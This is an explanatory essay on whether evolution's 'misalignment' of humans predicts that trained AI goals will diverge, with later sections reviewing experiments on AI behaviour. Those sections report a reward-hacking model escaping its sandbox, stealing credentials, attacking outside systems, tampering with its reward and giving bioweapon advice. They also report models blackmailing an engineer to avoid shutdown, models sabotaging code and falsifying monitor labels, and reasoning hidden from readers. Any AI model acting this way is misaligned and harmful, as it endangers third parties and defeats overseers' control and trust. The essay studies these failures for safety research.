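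The traits that selection favors also change. Some bacteria make a poison that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects them. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which the poison is worth making again. Human genes have gone through similar reversals, as when a *TYK2* variant became common in Europe and then rarer. If selection keeps changing what it favors, perhaps there was never a fixed objective for people to diverge from.

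*One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, an online comment, says that people who use the example of human misalignment often treat evolution's objective as the fitness of all genes for all time, and that without this assumption the example is much weaker evidence about AI.

One answer is that selection always favored whichever genes left more copies, even as the traits that achieved this changed. Similarly, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained against copies of itself, a tactic that worked early could fail later, but training always rewarded winning. Sotala replies that AlphaGo's training consistently pushed it toward winning positions, while the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

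Sotala seems to be right that no single desire would have served fitness in every period, so selection had little chance to build one. But this explains why people don't want fitness, rather than casting doubt on the claim that they don't.

A commenter under Sotala's post accepted most of the biology but argued that the analogy still holds. According to the commenter, the argument requires only that a drive that once reliably produced some result persists in a new environment but produces a different result there, whether selection had one objective or many. The commenter added that abstract drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, can lead to unprecedented behavior. For example, people eradicated smallpox, although for most of history nobody could even try to eliminate a disease.

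Sotala agrees that behavior can shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, and objects only to the stronger claim that history shows that a catastrophic shift is the default. Ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to destroy smallpox, even if the methods had baffled them. If an AI extended its goals in similarly recognizable ways, its makers might be happy with the results.

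Sotala also draws a hopeful lesson from parental care. Selection favored people who cared for their children, and people still care for them. Training an AI to care about human values may be more like this than like selecting for an abstract quantity such as fitness. If so, the human example is weak evidence that trained goals last.

This lesson depends on what training rewards. If developers reward answers that please people, the AI may develop a lasting tendency to please, even if the developers call it helpfulness. Sotala's correction therefore changes the question from whether an AI will keep the goal its developers named to whether they rewarded the trait they intended.

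Soares accepts that evolution can't really want anything, but doesn't find this comforting, because people's wishes are also vague and inconsistent. A powerful AI might likewise regard humans as too incoherent to have clear goals, and might not care about those goals even if they were clear.

### Human numbers as a sign of success

In 2023 Cannell argued that the human case is an example of successful alignment. He wrote that if the typical great ape species scores 1 for copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. The figure is reasonable, since there are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

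In the debate, Cannell turns this into a general argument. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world in pursuit of what human brains aim at, and human evolutionary success has risen enormously. Cannell concludes that any difference between the brain's aims and evolutionary success has done no significant damage. Cannell considers it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because in many species only a few individuals ever reproduce.

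The critic answers that selection within a species acts on relative fitness. Laland and Brown's argument from population growth is weak for the same reason. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 percent more children than other people, but makes them so quarrelsome that people have 10 percent fewer children once everyone carries it. The gene will spread anyway, leaving the population worse off. Population size is therefore a poor measure of what selection favored as human minds evolved.

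The critic also argues that technology gives people power, and power helps with almost any goal, so a growing population may show only that humans became powerful. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they have more freedom to choose. In the richest societies, they have fewer than two children each. Cannell calls it circular to dismiss human success as temporary, because this assumes the disaster in dispute. That is a fair reply to forecasts of extinction, but not to low birth rates, which are already on record. Those rates don't cancel the growth of the past 10,000 years, but they suggest that it was partly a by-product of conditions that no longer hold.

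*Have we really forsaken natural selection?* concludes, much as Cannell does, that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection". It concedes that a species obsessed with its own survival would probably do better, and that humans still run a great risk of destroying themselves. A reply to the essay says that the warning about AI still stands, because selection for fitness did not produce agents that pursue fitness robustly when their environment changes. Past success is also weak evidence of what happens at much greater levels of power, since ancestral humans reproduced successfully until their descendants invented the pill.

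Cannell expects a population of AI systems to be safer than any one of them, because their individual errors should average out. Suppose each system's goal is the intended one plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units. If the errors are independent, the average error of 10,000 systems has a standard deviation of

10 / √10,000 = 0.1 units.

But averaging does not remove errors that the systems share. A population of ten thousand people with a sweet tooth still has a sweet tooth on average, and copies of one AI would have the same flaws. Cannell, a leading optimist, accepts that the comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world. He likens this to one medieval person gaining magical powers, and puts the chance that the resulting world would still score well on fitness at between 50 and 90 percent. That leaves a 10 to 50 percent chance of a bad outcome in that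 case.

The critic changed position too, and now agrees that evolution has no goals about the long-run future, so people cannot be misaligned with it in the way an AI can be misaligned with its makers. The critic proposes the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. This version of the argument drops the suggestion that people went against evolution's wishes, but keeps the second and fifth steps.

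### One lineage and a list of failures

The remaining evidence can show that an AI *need not* want its training objective, but not that it *probably will not*. One clear counterexample is enough for the weaker conclusion, and the rarity of sperm donation provides it, even though someone picked that example because it was a failure. For the stronger conclusion, we would need to know how often selection produces such failures, and we can't learn that from a list of failures.

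Sweeteners, drugs and contraception are familiar examples because something went wrong, or at least looks odd. Drives that still work get less attention, such as thirst, which gets people to drink, and pain, which gets them to take their hands off hot stoves. The book also uses the example of the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to catch but also attracts mates, and so probably raises fitness. This example supports the claim that the results of selection are hard to predict, but not the claim that they diverge from fitness.

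Even a low failure rate could matter if one wrong goal were enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that 3 out of 40 human drives misfire badly in modern conditions (the numbers are invented), and that an AI acquires ten drives with the same independent risk. The chance that at least one misfires is

1 − (37/40)^10 ≈ 54 percent.

The claim that one misfire would be disastrous is a version of the earlier claim about ruin, and human history gives it little support. Humans have not died out, even though they want many things regardless of whether those things increase their fitness.

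The human examples also come from a single lineage, so they are not independent tests. Beetles that court bottles and turtles that crawl toward lamps support part of the argument, because they show that many species follow cues that can lose their connection with fitness. But people or other species changed those animals' surroundings. Only humans have used general intelligence to remake the world in pursuit of their own substitutes for fitness, which is what proponents of the argument expect an AI to do.

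One case should change our expectations only moderately. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who begins with no idea how often an event occurs. After *k* occurrences in *n* trials, the probability of another is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The estimated probability that an agent's goal will differ from the intended one is one-half before any trials. It rises to two-thirds if we count humans as one trial in which the agent didn't want what selection favored. The calculation assumes that training an AI is another trial of the same kind, and it doesn't estimate how much damage a different goal would do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their prediction of disaster on this case alone. They also argue that some unwanted goals will stay hidden until an AI is powerful, and that developers will be unable to find and correct them in time.

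## Whether training an AI resembles evolution

Even if humans are misaligned with evolution, this is evidence about AI only if the cause of that misalignment is also present when developers train a model. Training would have to shape an AI's goals as indirectly as selection on genes shapes human desires, and the AI would have to face conditions in use that its training did not cover. The developers would also have to be nearly as incapable of noticing and correcting the problem as natural selection is.

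### How selection and training change behavior

A genome builds a brain that can learn and has some built-in rewards, such as sweetness, warmth and other people's approval. The brain then learns for decades by strengthening and weakening the connections between its neurons. When the person dies, everything the brain learned disappears except what other people picked up, and the next generation starts with untrained brains. Selection affects beliefs and desires only indirectly, by making genes that led to more descendants slightly more common.

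A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn input text into output text. In gradient training, a program gives the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, and calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. If *θ* is a parameter, *L* the error and *η* the size of the step, the update is

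*θ* → *θ* − *η* d*L*/d*θ*.

A toy model multiplies its input by *θ*, which starts at 1. For the input 2 it outputs 2, but the right answer is 6. The squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to *θ* is −16, so with a step size of 0.05, *θ* rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. A second step raises the output to 4.56.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each update changes the parameters that produced the behavior. In this respect training is like ordinary learning, which changes the brain that produced the behavior, and unlike natural selection, which does not.

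### Pope's case for learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that learning within a lifetime is a closer analogue of AI training than evolution is. People who compare AI training to evolution often treat the ancestral environment as humans' training and modern life as their deployment. Pope objects that no individual went through both. Someone born today starts with an untrained brain and learns from modern surroundings, so ancestral and modern people are more like two separate training runs on different data, and it is unsurprising if they behave differently.

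Pope also finds it easy to explain why people don't aim at fitness, because none of the brain's built-in rewards refers to it. Developers, by contrast, can train a model directly on the behavior they want. Pope thinks human learning is a much better guide to AI than evolution is, though still not an especially good one.

This is a strong objection to treating modern adults as if they had Stone Age minds. But it doesn't rule out a mismatch in the rewards themselves. People learn to love ice cream by eating it because they have an innate liking for sweetness. That liking evolved in one environment and now guides what they learn in another.

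AI developers also build rewards, such as a program that checks whether the model's code passes a set of tests. Training reinforces whatever passes the tests, even if it doesn't do the job. In this version of the analogy, the developers correspond to selection, the scoring program to the taste for sugar, and training to a person's upbringing. The human case then becomes a warning about rewards that only roughly match what their designers want, which is a narrower argument than the original but harder to dismiss.

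### Why human abilities leapt ahead

Some AI safety researchers use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Human abilities did grow enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards, with little change to the brain. Pope attributes this to an inefficiency peculiar to evolution.

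Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two learning updates per second. That is about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step. In most species, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of their learning to their children through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure is very rough, because nobody has measured how much a brain update contributes compared with a generation of selection. But even if it is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

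AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process adjusts an inner learner. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer one, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Pope says that to repeat what happened in human evolution, developers would have to build a separate learner with rewards that didn't reflect their aims, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

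One reply is that human abilities seem to have jumped more than once. They jumped again after large numbers of modern humans came together, long after humans had begun to pass on knowledge. If intelligent beings tend to make such jumps whenever they can pool their work, the original bottleneck matters less.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they produce their own training data. But Pope expects these jumps to be smaller than the human one, and expects alignment methods to keep working after them. In 2023 Pope listed eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that no advance would make any of the methods useless. Researchers can test this prediction for each of the 88 combinations.

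Developers can also choose the training data, test a copy of a model in invented situations, examine what happens inside it and retrain it before release. Natural selection could not adjust human appetites to supermarkets before supermarkets existed. The developers' advantage depends on whether their tests reveal the problem, and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is becoming less reliable as evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can read this reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

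### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed this debate in January 2025. Byrnes agrees that human evolution isn't a great analogy for AI development, but draws a different lesson from human culture. People developed science and technology by coming up with ideas, keeping the ones that made sense and building on them for generations, without being given that knowledge as training data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning, and thinks an AI that can do it could also become far more capable without human examples.

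Experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not unwanted goals. When a beam breaks, an engineer learns that they were wrong about the strength of steel. If they want to build something harmful, this makes them better at building it but doesn't correct the goal. An AI that learns autonomously could therefore keep becoming more capable long after its developers last checked its goals, and gain options that no one considered when training it.

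Byrnes thinks the optimistic arguments apply better to language models that get most of their abilities from human writing, because the same writing teaches them a lot about what people value. The comparison with humans better fits future systems that learn mainly by trial and error and keep doing so without supervision, as people do.

Pope and Byrnes disagree less than they first appear to. Like Byrnes, Pope regards AI systems that refine their own training data as the riskier route to rapid progress, but he doubts that they could get far in a new field without fresh experiments. They disagree partly about how developers will build AI in the future. Today's leading models are somewhere in between. They begin with human text, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning based on outcomes, and warns that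 standard safety training may not carry over as well as it used to.

### A model that learned to cheat

Experiments, unlike analogies, can settle how far trained behavior carries over to new situations. As with turtles or sugar, a claim of mismatch needs a specific trait, two environments and a measured effect. Researchers can't raise copies of the same person in a Pleistocene camp and a modern city, but they can save a copy of an AI model, train it further, and compare the two versions in a situation that neither has met.

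Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of completing the task. They trained an early version of a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Then they tested it in simulations where it had new ways to cheat, some modeled on real security incidents.

The trained model, called Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted computer system. It stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing one of the targets as real. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The starting version never made an unauthorized attack.

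This result favors Yudkowsky and Soares on an important point. The developers meant their tasks to teach useful work, but the model learned to pursue the score, and used more harmful means when it had the chance. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no misaligned way to raise the score. Its misbehavior depended on a cue, much as the mayflies' mistake depended on polarized light. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task.

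Pope could fairly answer that the model learned what its training rewarded, as a theory based on ordinary learning would predict. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often normal training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that it could cheat on. Comparing the model with its starting version also can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. To separate them, researchers would need to train another copy of the starting version for equally long on the same tasks, repaired to prevent cheating.

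Still, the results weaken the claim that developers can easily notice and fix such problems. Hacker-Opus was very hard to identify with ordinary behavioral tests, and reward hacking is hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the model only in conversations without a grader might well have approved it.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues started with a failure that had already occurred. In fictional dilemmas, some Claude 4 models chose to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools such as email or file access, but in the tests they acted on their own and could use such tools. In mismatch terms, the trait was good behavior learned in conversation, and the new environment was independent work.

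The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then tested how often the copies blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
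| The same approach with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row gives the most reason to doubt that good examples are enough. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI avoiding almost the same temptation improved the model's behavior only modestly. The last row is much more encouraging. Its examples, in which a user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, are quite unlike the tests. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

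Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, training on advice about the same subject gave a misbehavior rate of 19 percent, hardly lower than with no additional training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model less harmful. That is encouraging, but those tasks promote the same kind of behavior as the documents. The benefits would be harder to preserve in training that rewarded cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning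 to cheat under those conditions.

This study supports Pope more than Yudkowsky and Soares. The developers found a failure, formed an idea of its cause, and greatly reduced it by choosing different data, none of which natural selection can do. But part of the evidence supports Soares's point about good behavior in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anyone who relied on the blackmail test would have overestimated how well aligned Sonnet 4.5 was.

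The researchers also tried many versions of their data while monitoring results on the same tests, so the best scores may partly reflect what happened to work on those tests. The separate audit reduces this concern. The models could not have recognized the blackmail scenario from their original training text, because Anthropic published it later.

### How widely the repairs work

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and test them on a model to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around its safeguards. The best methods reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers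 who had up to eight hours each.

This supports Pope's expectation that alignment methods will often carry over to more capable models, although a 4.7-fold increase in size is a modest test. It also shows AI contributing to alignment as well as to the abilities that make alignment harder. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about unwanted goals that no one has found yet.

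In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic used simulations to search for unfamiliar failures in models from six developers, including several newer than those in the blackmail study. They found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor other AI systems. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these cases can't show how common such behavior is. But they do show that models can do well on an older test and still have other problems.

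In December 2026, Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a developer may not get the goal that training seems to teach. A broad judgment about Anthropic's experience carries less weight than a controlled comparison, but this one comes from people with good reason to want the training to work. Lindsey's judgment is also compatible with the success of the advice data, since most of the other data that Kutasov and colleagues tried worked less well.

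A good record so far may not reassure someone who expects future systems to learn differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Byrnes is concerned about systems that would go on learning by themselves for years. The experiments mostly test models soon after training, and none lasted long enough to show what would happen to the goals of such systems.
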